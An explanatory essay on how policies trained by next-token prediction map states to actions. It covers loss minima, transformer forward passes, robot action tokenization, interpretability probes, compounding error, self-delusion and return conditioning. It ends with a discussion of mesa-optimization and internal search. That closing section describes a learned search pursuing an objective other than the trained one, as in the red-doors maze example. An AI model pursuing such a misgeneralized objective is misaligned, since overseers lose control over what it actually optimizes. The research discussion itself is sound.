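# How a policy trained by next-token prediction turns states into actions, and where an internal search would sit

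## How a next-token predictor turns a state into an action

Next-token prediction trains a neural network on recorded sequences of tokens. A token is one item from a fixed vocabulary, such as a piece of a word, a chess move, or a small step of a robot arm. The network takes in the beginning of a sequence and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training adjusts the network until it gives a high probability to the token that did come next. Large language models are first trained this way. If the tokens represent actions, and a system carries out the ones the network predicts, the network is a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each available action based on the sequence so far.

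Researchers disagree about how such a policy produces its probabilities. It may map features of the situation directly to an action, or it may search, which here means representing several options, comparing them by some standard and choosing based on that comparison. Either account has to fit what training minimises and what the network computes for one prediction.

### The loss and its minimum

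Call everything in the sequence so far the context, $c$, and call the action that the recorded actor took next $a$. The network gives that action some probability $p(a \mid c)$, and the cross-entropy loss for this one prediction is

$$\text{loss} = -\log p(a \mid c).$$

With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.01 when the network gives the correct token a probability of 0.99, and 4.6 when it gives that token a probability of 0.01. Training lowers the average loss over the whole data set by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes each of the network's parameters a little in the direction that reduces the loss.

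Now suppose that one context occurs often, and that the actors did not all do the same thing in it. Let $q(a \mid c)$ be the share of them who took action $a$. The average loss in that context is

$$-\sum_a q(a \mid c)\,\log p(a \mid c) = H(q) + \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p).$$

The entropy $H(q)$ measures how varied the recorded choices were. It depends only on the data, so no network can bring the loss below it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}$, measures how far the network's probabilities are from the recorded shares. It is never negative and is zero only when the two agree on every action. The loss is therefore lowest when the network gives each action a probability equal to how often recorded actors took it in that context, regardless of whether the action turned out well.

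Learning a policy by predicting the actions of recorded demonstrators is called behavioural cloning. Suppose that 70 of 100 demonstrators go left at a road junction and 30 go right. A policy that gives left the probability $p$ has an average loss of $-0.7\ln p - 0.3\ln(1-p)$. The loss is lowest where its slope is zero, which happens when $0.7/p = 0.3/(1-p)$, so $p = 0.7$. The loss there is 0.611, compared with 0.693 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.765 at $p = 0.9$. A policy that gives left a probability above 0.7 therefore has a higher loss, even if left is the correct road.

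A probability of 0.7 is not yet a turn of the wheel. Some rule outside the network has to convert it into one, and the common rules behave quite differently:

- Always taking the likeliest action sends the vehicle left every time. If left leads to the town and right into a swamp, this policy does better than the average demonstrator, and it does so by counting votes, without any foresight. If the majority was wrong, it ends in the swamp every time.
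- Sampling, which means drawing an action at random according to the probabilities, sends the vehicle left about 70 times in 100 and so reproduces the demonstrators' mistakes at the demonstrators' rate.
- A temperature setting $T$ lies between the two. It raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to one. At $T = 0.5$ the 0.7 becomes 0.84.

The context can change the probability of going left more than any of these rules can. Suppose that 40 of the 100 demonstrators were experts, of whom 38 went left, and 60 were novices, of whom 32 went left. If each recorded sequence opens with a token for the driver's skill, the best estimate of that probability is 38/40, or 0.95, after "expert" and 32/60, or 0.53, after "novice". An operator who wants expert driving can start the sequence with the "expert" token without changing the model's weights.

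Earlier behaviour in the sequence can partly replace such a label. Suppose 90% of experts and 30% of novices took a short cut a mile back, and that within each group this choice was unrelated to the turn at the junction. If the context has no skill token but includes the short cut, the odds are two to one that the driver is an expert, and the best prediction for left rises from 0.70 to 0.81. The outputs of a network that reaches the minimum must match this inference, however the network computes them.

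All of this describes an ideal case. Real contexts seldom repeat, since no two camera images are identical, and a context that occurs only once gives no useful estimate of how often each action follows it. The network's output for a new image depends on which training images have similar learned features, which the formula does not specify. The formula also covers only contexts in the data, and a policy in use can drift away from those as its errors accumulate.

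### One forward pass

Nearly all the networks discussed here are transformers, which process a sequence through a stack of layers. One run from input to output is called a forward pass. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps for a lay audience, and the junction can illustrate them.

The state has to be converted into tokens. A tokenizer splits a text description of the junction ("expert; narrow road; junction; signpost to town on the left") into words and pieces of words. The split depends on the tokenizer's vocabulary. For example, the language model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. For a camera image, a separate encoder turns patches of the image into vectors that enter the sequence in the same way.

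The embedding step then turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In OpenVLA, an open robot policy, the list has 4,096 entries. From here on, each token position has a column of vectors, one per layer.

A layer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward part. Attention lets a position bring in information from other positions by computing a weight for each and adding a weighted mixture of what they hold. A mask limits attention to the position itself and earlier ones. At the last position, where the network must produce the turn, attention might bring in "left" from the signpost and "expert" from the start. The feed-forward part works on each position separately. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, write its output as a sum of vectors fixed by training, each multiplied by an amount that depends on the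 current input.

Both parts add their results to the vector that was already there. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026) gives the rule for a whole layer as

$$z^{i+1} = z^i + f^i(z^i),$$

where $z^i$ is the vector after $i$ layers and $f^i$ is whatever the next layer computes from it. The running vector at a position is its residual stream. Because layers add, something that an early layer wrote can survive to the end, unless a later layer cancels it.

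After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector at the last position into one score for each token in the vocabulary. Exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials gives probabilities. If "left" scores 0.85 higher than "right" and all other tokens score very low, "left" gets a probability of about 70% and "right" about 30%. A sampling rule picks a token, the system appends it to the sequence, and the network runs again to predict the next token.

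The weights and the number of layers are fixed, so the model performs the same number of sequential computing steps before the next token at an easy junction as at a hard one. The activations, which are the vectors at each layer and position, are new for each input. At any layer, a later position can use what earlier positions computed up to that layer. Practical systems store these earlier activations and reuse them, which doesn't change the result because the mask keeps earlier positions independent of later ones. Information thus moves upwards through the layers and forwards along the sequence. A result that appears only in the final layer can reach the lower layers only through the chosen token, which becomes part of the input to the next run.

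### Cutting movement into tokens

Vision-language-action policies use this mechanism to control robots. They take camera images and a written instruction, usually with readings of the robot's joints, and output movements. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Jeong, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes how a physical state $x$, which the network never receives, gives rise to an observation $o$. The network maps $o$ to an internal representation, and the policy draws an action from a distribution that depends on that representation. The action changes the state, and the process repeats.

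An action here is a short list of continuous numbers. *Mamba-based Selective State Space Modeling Improves the Accuracy-Complexity Tradeoff of SmolVLA* (2026) lists seven for the small policy SmolVLA: three for how far the gripper should shift, three for how it should rotate, and one to open or close it. The policy produces 50 such actions at a time.

To predict these numbers as tokens, designers have to make them discrete. The simplest scheme divides the range of each number into bins and gives each bin a token. If a shift can run from −5 to +5 centimetres, 100 one-millimetre bins cover it, with a rounding error of up to half a millimetre. RT-1, RT-2 and OpenVLA use bins, according to *Lost in Reconstruction* (Li, Jangir and colleagues, 2026). Other designs learn a codebook of typical short movements, or convert a stretch of movement into frequencies and compress those, as the FAST tokenizer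 does. The new tokens need a place in a language model's vocabulary, so designers usually reassign a small set of tokens that hardly ever occur in text, as Häon and colleagues describe.

Training then proceeds exactly as it does for text. *Coarse-to-Control* (2026), a policy that also emits planning tokens ahead of its movements, has the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_k \log p(z_k \mid x, z_{<k}),$$

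where $x$ now stands for the images, the instruction and the robot's joint readings, $z_k$ is the $k$-th action token and $z_{<k}$ are the action tokens before it. During training those earlier tokens come from the recording, and in use they come from the policy itself.

Converting continuous movements into discrete tokens can discard useful information. Cross-entropy penalizes a policy equally for putting probability on a wrong bin whether that bin is next to the right one or at the far end of the range. Li and colleagues measured how much information a robot's movements carry about the verb in the instruction ("push", "fold", "sweep"). Continuous movements carried about 1.26 bits. Tokens from every tokenizer designed only to reproduce the movement carried less, and stronger compression generally lost more. Policies using a tokenizer designed to also preserve the instruction succeeded in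 71.9% of simulated tasks, compared with 42.7% for the same kind of codebook without that requirement and 31.2% for FAST.

Several newer policies, including π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, replace action tokens with a separate module, called an action expert, that produces continuous movements by flow matching. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) describes how the module is trained. A recorded movement $x_1$ is mixed with random noise $x_0$ in some proportion, and the module learns to output the difference $x_1 - x_0$. In use, the module starts from noise and moves step by step in the direction it predicts. This is still behavioural cloning, and it can still represent demonstrators choosing different actions in the same state, since different noise can lead to different movements. A network that had to output a single steering angle under a squared-error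 loss could not. With left at −30 degrees and right at +30, the output that minimises its expected loss at the 70–30 junction is −12 degrees, which follows neither road. Findings about flow-matching policies are therefore evidence about imitation in general, and only indirect evidence about next-token prediction.

### Where action information appears in the layers

Studies from 2025 and 2026 have examined the internals of these policies, mostly with probes. A probe is a small model trained to recover information from a network's activations. *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States* (2025) describes 66 probes on OpenVLA, two for each of 33 hidden layers. One probe in each pair is trained to recover how objects are arranged, such as whether the bowl is on the plate, and the other to recover the state of the action, such as whether the gripper is holding the bowl or should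 move towards the plate.

Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, compared four policies, two with action tokens and two with flow matching. Linear probes explained 81 to 100% of the variance in the position of the robot's hand. They recovered its orientation somewhat less well and the coming movement markedly less well, though still to a useful degree. In the token-based policies, the activations came from the first forward pass, so some information about the movement is present before the policy produces any action token. It is unclear how much this means, because if demonstrators nearly always do the same thing in a given position, a probe could work out the movement from the position alone. Consistent with this, the scores for movements were roughly a third lower on recordings of real robots than on LIBERO,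 a simulated benchmark, while the scores for positions were nearly the same. Buurmeijer and colleagues suggest two possible explanations, a rigid link between state and action in the simulated demonstrations and noisier movements in the real world. Their scores are for the best layer in each case and do not show where in the network the information is.

In *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025) probed four layers for information about how the scene changes between the present image and a later one. When the later image was one step ahead, linear probes had some success on all four groups of LIBERO tasks at layers 7, 15 and 22, but on only one group at layer 30. They interpret this as evidence of an internal world model. The probes may instead be picking up the upcoming action, because a network that is about to output "move left" already contains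 information about how the next image will differ.

In a more demanding test, Jeong and colleagues examined whether a linear readout can use the present activations to predict where a candidate series of movements would lead. They proved that a representation with this property exists for a broad class of physical systems. In a trained policy, OpenVLA-OFT, they found linear readouts competitive with much more flexible ones. But the researcher supplies the candidate movements in this test, so the result does not show that the network itself compares options, even if its activations would support such a comparison.

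Häon and colleagues looked at the weights instead. They took the vectors that feed-forward layers add to the residual stream and checked which vocabulary tokens each one favours. In OpenVLA and π0, action tokens made up at least a few percent of the favoured tokens in every layer, and their share was largest in the last. The team found no sharp border between layers that handle the task and layers that handle control. When they activated groups of neurons associated with "up" while the policy ran, the arm moved by 0.007 on their measure for early layers, 0.086 for late layers and 0.098 for all layers. Buurmeijer and colleagues, however, saw less response in later layers when they pushed the activations of related policies along directions their probes had found. They attribute this partly to activations growing with depth, which gives a push of constant size a smaller relative effect.

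Attention also changes with depth in *EWAM* (2026), a robot model that predicts future video along with actions. In the first ten layers, the positions that compute the action direct 75% of their attention to the instruction and the current image. In the last ten, they direct 60% to the action positions themselves. These attention weights show where information could come from, but not how the network uses it.

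Activation patching can test whether a model uses the information in an activation. It replaces an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from another and checks whether the output changes accordingly. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", and patching in an activation from a run on the Eiffel Tower changes the answer to "Paris". Wulff and Cangelosi patched the action modules of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 between runs with intact and corrupted instructions. In GR00T N1.7, the instruction had its effect mainly in regularly spaced early layers that attend to the language model. In π0.5, the effect was spread over the earliest layers and certain later ones. So far, there is little evidence that instructions take effect in the same place in all robot policies.

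A policy may also not use information that can be read from its activations. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) used late-layer activations to identify which type of instruction a policy had received, with over 99% accuracy in each of the five policies they tested. But one of those policies, OpenVLA-OFT, completed 96% of the tasks in one LIBERO group even when the instruction was blank.

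### Agents whose actions are tool calls

A language-model agent is a language model in a loop with other software. Its context holds the user's request, the model's earlier output and the results of earlier steps. Its actions are tool calls, which are short strings in an agreed format that request an operation such as opening a file, running code or querying a database. The model produces the string one token at a time. The software recognises the format, executes the call and appends the result to the context, and the model then continues predicting tokens from the updated context.

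The probability of a whole call is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If the tool's name gets 0.9, the file name after it 0.8 and the closing symbol 0.99, the call has a probability of 0.71. The model outputs the tool's name before the file name, so any comparison of complete calls would have to happen before or during the pass that produces the first token, or in text written beforehand. Developers usually then train such agents by reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of outputs that earned a reward, so the finished policy no longer purely imitates recorded text.

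### What the loss leaves open

The loss determines the input-output behaviour that training aims for on the training data, but not the algorithm that produces it. At the junction, very different programs can reach the minimum loss. One stores a table of junctions with the share of drivers who went left at each. Another uses a rule that wider roads are more popular. A third uses a map to compare the lengths of the two routes, then allows for the share of drivers who misjudge them. If all three give left a probability of 0.7 at this junction and match the data at every other, they have the same loss, and nothing in the data favours one over the others. Their predictions differ when a road is closed or a junction is unlike any in the recordings.

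If the basket is always in about the same place in a robot's training demonstrations, "find the basket and go to it" and "go to this point above the table" predict the same movements. Grant and colleagues report that when they moved the basket five centimetres, a policy that had reliably put a soup tin into the basket put the tin down outside it. To see what the policy's activations represented, they recorded them during one task and injected them into the action module of π0.5 while it faced a different scene and instruction. In 99.6% of 1,968 episodes, the arm followed the path from the recorded task, towards where that task's objects had been. The effect was much weaker in two other policies, at 52% for SmolVLA and 57% for GR00T N1.5.

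They repeated the test on a physical arm, moving the object 10 to 15 centimetres from its position in the recorded task. With the injection, the arm went to the old coordinates in all 50 trials and closed there, whether or not anything was in that spot. Without it, the arm went to the object's new position. The injection went into layers 16 and 17 of an 18-layer module, so the experiment establishes that π0.5 represents its target as coordinates by that depth. The trials without the injection show that earlier computation can derive those coordinates from the image, at least for shifts of this size. The soup tin case shows that this sometimes fails, and a training loss computed on demonstrations with the basket in its usual place would not have revealed the failure.

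## What happens when the predictor acts on its own outputs

When a next-token predictor gets a driver's turn wrong in training, its loss goes up, but the next prediction still starts from wherever the recorded driver went. When the policy is driving, the next prediction starts from wherever its own action led. After a wrong turn, its context includes both the turn and the camera image of the wrong road. A policy that predicts well can therefore still drive badly, because its errors can build on each other. It can also treat its own past actions as if they reflected a demonstrator's knowledge, since every action in the training data came from a demonstrator who may have known more than it does.

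### Compounding error

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the standard bound on the damage. Suppose that, on the states an expert visits, a policy differs from the expert with probability $\epsilon$. Each step costs between 0 and 1, and $J$ is the expected total cost over $T$ steps. Then

$$J(\text{policy}) \le J(\text{expert}) + T^2\epsilon.$$

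One factor of $T$ comes from the number of steps at which the first mistake can happen, and the other from the number of later steps that mistake can spoil. With $\epsilon = 0.001$, suppose a policy never returns to the expert's route after leaving it and incurs the full cost at every step from then on. Its expected extra cost is about 5 over 100 steps and about 19 over 200, within the bound's 10 and 40. If mistakes had no lasting effect, the expected extra cost would be 0.1 and 0.2.

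Pure sequence prediction has the same problem. Suppose each bit in a sequence should copy the one before, and a model given the correct previous bit gets the next one wrong once in 1,000 times on average. When its input is its own previous output instead, one copying error makes every later bit wrong until another error reverses it. For this error rate, a formula that Ross and colleagues quote for next-output prediction gives 4.7 expected wrong bits over 100 bits and 284 over 1,000.

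Their remedy, Dataset Aggregation or DAgger, collects expert corrections on the learner's own states. The learner first trains on ordinary demonstrations. It then acts, and the expert labels each state it reaches with the action the expert would have taken. The learner retrains on these examples and all the earlier ones, and the cycle repeats. Apart from a constant, the extra cost is now at most $uT\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the error rate on states that the learners themselves reach and $u$ is the most that one mistake can add to the cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If a driver can steer back onto the road within a few seconds, $u$ is small and the extra cost grows in proportion to $T$. If the mistake sends the car off a cliff, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the guarantee is no better than before.

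The $T^2$ bound is a worst case that depends only on how often the policy errs. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) gives a milder result for the cross-entropy loss. If some network in the class under training could reproduce the demonstrator exactly, the quality of generated sequences improves with more data at a rate that doesn't depend on their length. If none could, as is presumably usual with human demonstrators, quality declines as the sequences get longer.

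Errors can grow much faster when actions are continuous. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that they can grow exponentially with the number of steps, regardless of how hard the demonstrations are to fit. If each step enlarges a deviation by 10%, an error of one millimetre becomes almost 12 centimetres after 50 steps. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) interprets such results as showing that a better learning procedure alone cannot solve the problem. It studies two other changes: committing to several actions at a time, as SmolVLA does with 50, and collecting more exploratory demonstrations.

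Language-model agents drift too, because an early mistake stays in their context for the rest of the task. In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) trained two small Qwen3 models to repair software, with a larger model as teacher. At each turn, they randomly chose whether to carry out the teacher's or the student's action, and they increased the student's share over training. The teacher labelled every state either way. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, the smaller student solved 27.3% of tasks after this training, compared with 22.9% after imitating only the teacher's successful runs. The larger student solved 29.8% and 23.4%, respectively.

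They also measured the drift directly, as the KL divergence between student and teacher in contexts the smaller student reached by itself. Under plain imitation it fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126 later in training. In the mixed runs it stayed near 0.10. Letting the student act alone from the start, with the teacher scoring its tokens, worked less well (23.4% and 26.2%). Li and colleagues attribute this to weak students getting stuck early, which leaves the teacher scoring hopeless attempts.

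*Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) uses a simpler mixture. The student starts a task, and at a random turn the expert model takes over and finishes it. The expert is not told that another model produced the earlier steps.

### Taking one's own action as evidence

More data and a better fit reduce compounding error. Another problem remains even if the network predicts the demonstrator perfectly.

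In each of many trials, a prize lies behind door 1 or door 2 with equal probability, and a demonstrator who knows where it is opens the right door. Half the recordings read "door 1, prize" and half read "door 2, prize". A network trained on them correctly predicts that the demonstrator will open each door with probability 0.5 and will find the prize with probability 1 after opening either door.

Now the network has to play. It samples door 1, and the choice enters its context. It still gives "prize" a probability of 1, although its choice was a coin toss and the prize is there only half the time. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, work through a version with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog, and call the error a self-delusion. In the recordings, the position of the prize determined the door, so the door was good evidence of the position:

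$$P(\text{prize at 1} \mid \text{door 1}) = \frac{1 \times 0.5}{1 \times 0.5 + 0 \times 0.5} = 1.$$

The 1 in the denominator is the chance that the demonstrator would open door 1 if the prize were there, and the 0 is the chance if the prize were elsewhere. The network would have opened door 1 half the time in either case, so these numbers don't describe it.

The remedy is to treat the network's own action as an intervention, written $\mathrm{do}(\text{door 1})$. An intervention comes from outside the recorded process, so the action carries no information about its usual causes. The probabilities of the demonstrator's choice drop out of the formula, and $P(\text{prize at 1} \mid \mathrm{do}(\text{door 1}))$ is 0.5, as it was before. The network's observation when the door opens still counts as ordinary evidence.

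When an imitator counts its own choices as the expert's, its error can grow over several rounds. Ortega and colleagues simulated a choice among five slot machines, where the best pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. The expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose an imitator starts out considering all five machines equally likely to be the best, then plays machine 3 and wins nothing. If it counts that choice as the expert's, its probability that machine 3 is the best rises from 0.20 to 0.33, despite the loss. If it treats the choice as an intervention, the probability falls to 0.08. In one of the three runs where the imitator counted its choices as the expert's, it played machine 3 in 19 of 20 rounds and won five times, although machine 1 was the best. Another of those runs also settled on a wrong machine. In all three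 runs with interventions, the imitator played machine 1 in at least four of the last five rounds.

To train a network this way, Ortega and colleagues let it choose its own action and then penalise it for giving the expert's action a low probability. The data collection resembles DAgger's, but the expert has to know the hidden fact, such as where the prize is. Because the network chose its earlier actions without access to this fact, it learns not to treat them as evidence of where the prize is. This method doesn't work with fixed recordings. If the demonstrator opened door 2 and the network picks door 1, the recording doesn't show what would have followed. Switching to a recording that starts with door 1 doesn't help, because the prize was in a different place in that recording. Ortega and colleagues leave open the problem of how to learn from recordings alone.

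The problem disappears if the observations reveal whatever the demonstrator knew. With a glass door, conditioning and intervening give the same answer. *Outcome-Aware Agents* (Madapathi, 2026) states the general condition, which is that the agent sees the full state and nothing unobserved affects both the action and the outcome. The paper also tests learned models that predict the effects of actions in small synthetic systems. Forcing each model to treat an action as setting a variable reduced unsafe choices. On a scale where 0 is a planner with the true system and 1 is a planner that ignores its actions, a small transformer improved from 0.45 to 0.36 on the smaller systems. The training actions were random, so they contained no hidden knowledge from a demonstrator. The gain shows that networks can misrepresent their own actions even without such hidden knowledge.

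Acting during training may teach a network to distinguish changes it caused from external ones, without an explicit rule. In *From Prediction to Self* (2026), a tiny predictor's action altered one of its four input channels. After the experimenters disconnected the action, the predictor's accuracy recovered to 74.8% of its earlier level, compared with 57.2% for a control group in which statistically matched noise had replaced the action. The paper interprets this as a sign that the network had implicitly learned the distinction. Recovery after a disconnection measures that only indirectly, and the network is far simpler than a language model.

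For language models, the hidden facts are what the writers of the training text knew. Someone who writes "the meeting is on Tuesday" has usually checked. A model may sample "Tuesday" without information about the day, but it then continues as if the meeting were on Tuesday. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food assistant that says there are cheeseburgers, accepts the customer's correction that there are only tacos, and says there are cheeseburgers when asked again. They expect the effect to be small when the context makes the facts clear and large when it is ambiguous.

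The recent corrections for software agents may not solve this problem. The teacher that Li and colleagues used sees the same history as the student and has no private knowledge of the answer, so it too could mistake a student's guess about the location of a bug for an informed one. An expert model that takes over halfway without notice could make the same mistake.

### Asking for an outcome

An operator can also steer a policy by choosing what it is conditioned on, as with the "expert" token at the junction. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu et al., 2021) uses a number instead of a token. In its training sequences, each state and action follows a return-to-go, which is the sum of the rewards from that step to the end of the recording. The network learns to predict each action from the returns, states and actions before it. In use, the operator enters the return they want, and the system subtracts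 each reward from that number as it arrives.

In one demonstration, the training data consisted of random walks on a graph, with a reward of −1 for each step until the goal. When the researchers asked for the highest return available from each node, the network produced shortest paths, though none of the recorded walks had been generated to find one. On simulated walking and running tasks, Decision Transformer averaged 74.7, where 100 is an expert's score, compared with 46.4 for plain behavioural cloning and 63.9 for a leading method that learns the value of actions. Chen and colleagues also found that cloning only the best-scoring part of the data often matched Decision Transformer when data was plentiful, which suggests that requesting a high return mostly makes the network imitate the better demonstrations.

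In *A Generalist Agent* (2022), Reed, Żołna and colleagues trained Gato on 604 tasks. The same weights could caption an image, play an Atari game or stack blocks with a robot arm. The context determined which task Gato performed and whether it output text, button presses or joint torques. *A Generalist Dynamics Model for Control* (2023) points out that Gato was a behavioural-cloning policy in all its control tasks. That paper instead used a similar network to predict the results of actions, and put a separate planning procedure around that network.

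Asking for a return fails when returns depend on luck. Suppose a gamble pays 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing, while a safe action always pays 5. The gamble is worth 1 on average. For a return $g$ in state $s$, Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, write the ideal conditioned policy as

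$$\pi(a \mid s, g) = \beta(a \mid s)\,\frac{P(g \mid s, a)}{P(g \mid s)},$$

where $\beta$ is the recorded actors' policy. If they chose each action half the time, asking for 10 gives the gamble a probability of $0.5 \times 0.1 / 0.05 = 1$. The safe action gets zero, because it never paid 10. The result would be the same if only one actor in a thousand had gambled. An operator who asks for the best return on record therefore gets an average of 1, when 5 was available for certain.

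Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, demonstrated this failure in a gambling environment, and even unlimited data does not fix it. Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, in *Dichotomy of Control*, also trace it to high returns that result more from randomness than from the actions. Ortega and colleagues consider it another case of self-delusion, because the calculation treats the operator's request for 10 as evidence that the gamble paid off.

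Asking for 5 would solve this case, but sometimes no request makes the policy choose the best action reliably. Brandfonbrener and colleagues give an example in which a good action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 and a bad one with probability 0.1, and the recorded actors took the good action only 10% of the time. Asking for 1 makes the policy take the good action 50% of the time. Its average reward is then 0.5, which is better than the actors' 0.18 but well below the 0.9 it would get by always taking the good action.

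They also prove when the method does work, given unlimited data and a network that can fit it:

- The requested return must occur in the data, with probability at least $\alpha$ from every starting state.
- The environment must be nearly deterministic, so that rewards and next states depart from a fixed rule with probability at most $\epsilon$.
- The target must go down by exactly the reward received at each step.

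The policy then falls short of the requested return by at most $\epsilon(1/\alpha + 2)H^2$ over $H$ steps. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, this bound is 1.2 out of a possible 10 over ten steps. Over 100 steps it is 120 out of a possible 100, so it guarantees nothing. In a fully deterministic environment, asking for the best achievable return gives an optimal policy, provided that the data contains that return. This can take many recordings, and Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct a case where the number needed grows exponentially with $H$. They also show that return conditioning cannot in general join the good first half of one recording to the good second half of another, which methods that estimate the value of each state can do.

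*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) still reports these limits. Later work has mostly changed what the operator asks for. Paster and colleagues condition on the average return of a type of behaviour, which is 1 for the gamble and 5 for the safe action, so asking for the highest average selects the safe action. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the reweighting formula to several returns together, so a single request can cover more than one objective.

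*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) proves that imitating only the actions that led to success never lowers the success rate, provided that "success" matches the real objective. Russo makes it match by scaling each return to lie between 0 and 1 and using the result as the probability of labelling the recording a success. In the example, the safe action is labelled a success half the time and the gamble one time in ten. If the actors chose each action equally often, the conditioned policy picks the safe action with probability $0.5/(0.5+0.1) = 0.83$, and the average return rises from 3 to 4.33. A second round on data from the new policy raises the probability of the safe action to 96%.

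The relative gain in a state equals the squared ratio of the standard deviation to the mean of the actions' success rates. Here that is $(0.2/0.3)^2$, or 44%. If two actions succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, the method closes only 1% of the gap to the better one. Counting only returns above a high threshold as successes can speed up improvement, but Russo shows that a threshold set too high again favours volatile actions with poor averages. Luck also matters less in pure text generation, where choosing a token always adds that token to the sequence, than for an agent that sends a query to a server, where the same query may change the state in different ways.

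### Goal-directed behaviour without search

A policy for the gamble could be a table with three rows: gamble if the requested return is 10, act safely if it is 5, and gamble if it is 0. The table only records which action preceded which return. Looking up a row isn't search, because it doesn't compare options. The policy would still look as if it had considered where each action leads, because its action changes to suit the requested return.

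The same holds when a policy does better than its demonstrators. In the graph example, the random walkers tried many routes, and the return labels, added afterwards, marked which were short. The training data therefore contained much of the comparison between routes before the policy took a step. Reaching a requested goal, even one that no demonstrator pursued, is therefore not evidence of an internal search, but it doesn't rule one out either. A network that recalls similar states and one that simulates where each action leads could give the same probabilities on the recorded states, just as different programs could all match the junction data.

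## What counts as an internal search and where it could sit

Recall and search can produce the same outputs on the recorded states, so a definition of search has to refer to the computation. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) proposed the definition that later writers on this question start from, in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimizer if it internally searches a space of possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective function, which gives each option a number for how good it is. The system must also represent that function explicitly.

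Hubinger and colleagues use a bottle cap as an example of something the definition excludes. The cap holds water in the bottle because a person compared designs and chose a good one, but the cap itself compares nothing. They say the same of image classifiers in general. Training reduced the classifier's errors, but the finished network maps pixels to labels without comparing alternatives.

If training produces a network that runs a search, there are two optimizers. Gradient descent is the base optimizer, which searches for weights that lower the training loss. The network is a mesa-optimizer, which searches for outputs or plans that score well on its own objective. The term refers to the whole network, not a separate agent inside it. Hubinger and colleagues use TreeQN, an agent whose designers built a tree search into its network, to illustrate how a mesa-optimizer could work if training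 found such a search by itself.

The objective an agent's search pursues can differ from the one training rewards. Suppose training rewards an agent for reaching doors in a maze, and every door in training is red. An agent that searches for routes to red things earns full reward. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, it competently plans a route to the furniture. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search tends to come with a coherent objective, but note that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for one.

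### Selection and control

In *Selection vs Control*, Demski objects that this definition covers only one of two things that people call optimization. A selection process can try any option in its space, get a score for it and try another, and only its final output matters. A controller, by contrast, gets one attempt. A heat-seeking missile flies a single path, correcting it from sensor readings, and can't go back to try another. It may have an explicit aim and a simple model of where the target is moving, but it still isn't selecting if it steers by a formula.

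A chess program is a controller during the game because it can't take back a move, but within each turn it selects among many possible moves. Demski regards search inside a controller as the best known way to build a powerful one. But plants achieve complicated things with no apparent target represented anywhere, so a policy without internal search could still be effective. In Demski's view, such a policy could also be badly misaligned, though not because it had planned a betrayal.

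The boundary between selection and control is blurred. If checking an option takes almost no effort, a process can check them all and take the best. As checking takes more effort, the process depends more on making a good first guess, which is control. A search algorithm also has to decide which option to check next, and because every check takes time, that decision is a control problem. Demski ends up unsure whether the two terms distinguish kinds of systems or ways of analysing them. Any policy that acts in the world is a controller, so the dispute about next-token predictors is whether they also select before each action.

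### Why the definition is hard to apply

The word "search" covers very different procedures. Random search generates options at random and keeps the best. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts a single option. Binary search starts with every option and discards half at each step. The options may be actions, end states or intermediate states. A definition that includes all of this has to be something like "start with some options, keep changing the set, and finish with one action". Nearly any layered network fits that description, so no experiment could show that such a network doesn't search. A definition tied to one algorithm, such as Monte Carlo tree search, is easy to test but would exclude networks that search in other ways.

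Defining search by its results doesn't help either. *Searching for Search* (NicholasKees and janus, 2022) considers the idea that an optimizing system moves reliably towards a small set of target states from many starting points. An image classifier does that internally, since it narrows a vast range of pictures down to one label, layer by layer, but few people who worry about mesa-optimization have this kind of process in mind.

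NicholasKees and janus also argue that a search may not involve the options an outsider would list. Choosing one chess move out of 32 takes five bits of selection, because $2^5 = 32$. Suppose the opponent is threatening the queen and only four moves deal with the threat. Noticing the threat narrows the choice from 32 moves to four, which accounts for three of the five bits before the network has compared any two moves. Choosing among the remaining four accounts for the other two. A researcher who looked for 32 scored moves in the activations would not find them, even though the network had searched. NicholasKees and janus expect a general-purpose search to work on such constraints, because the same constraint helps with many goals.

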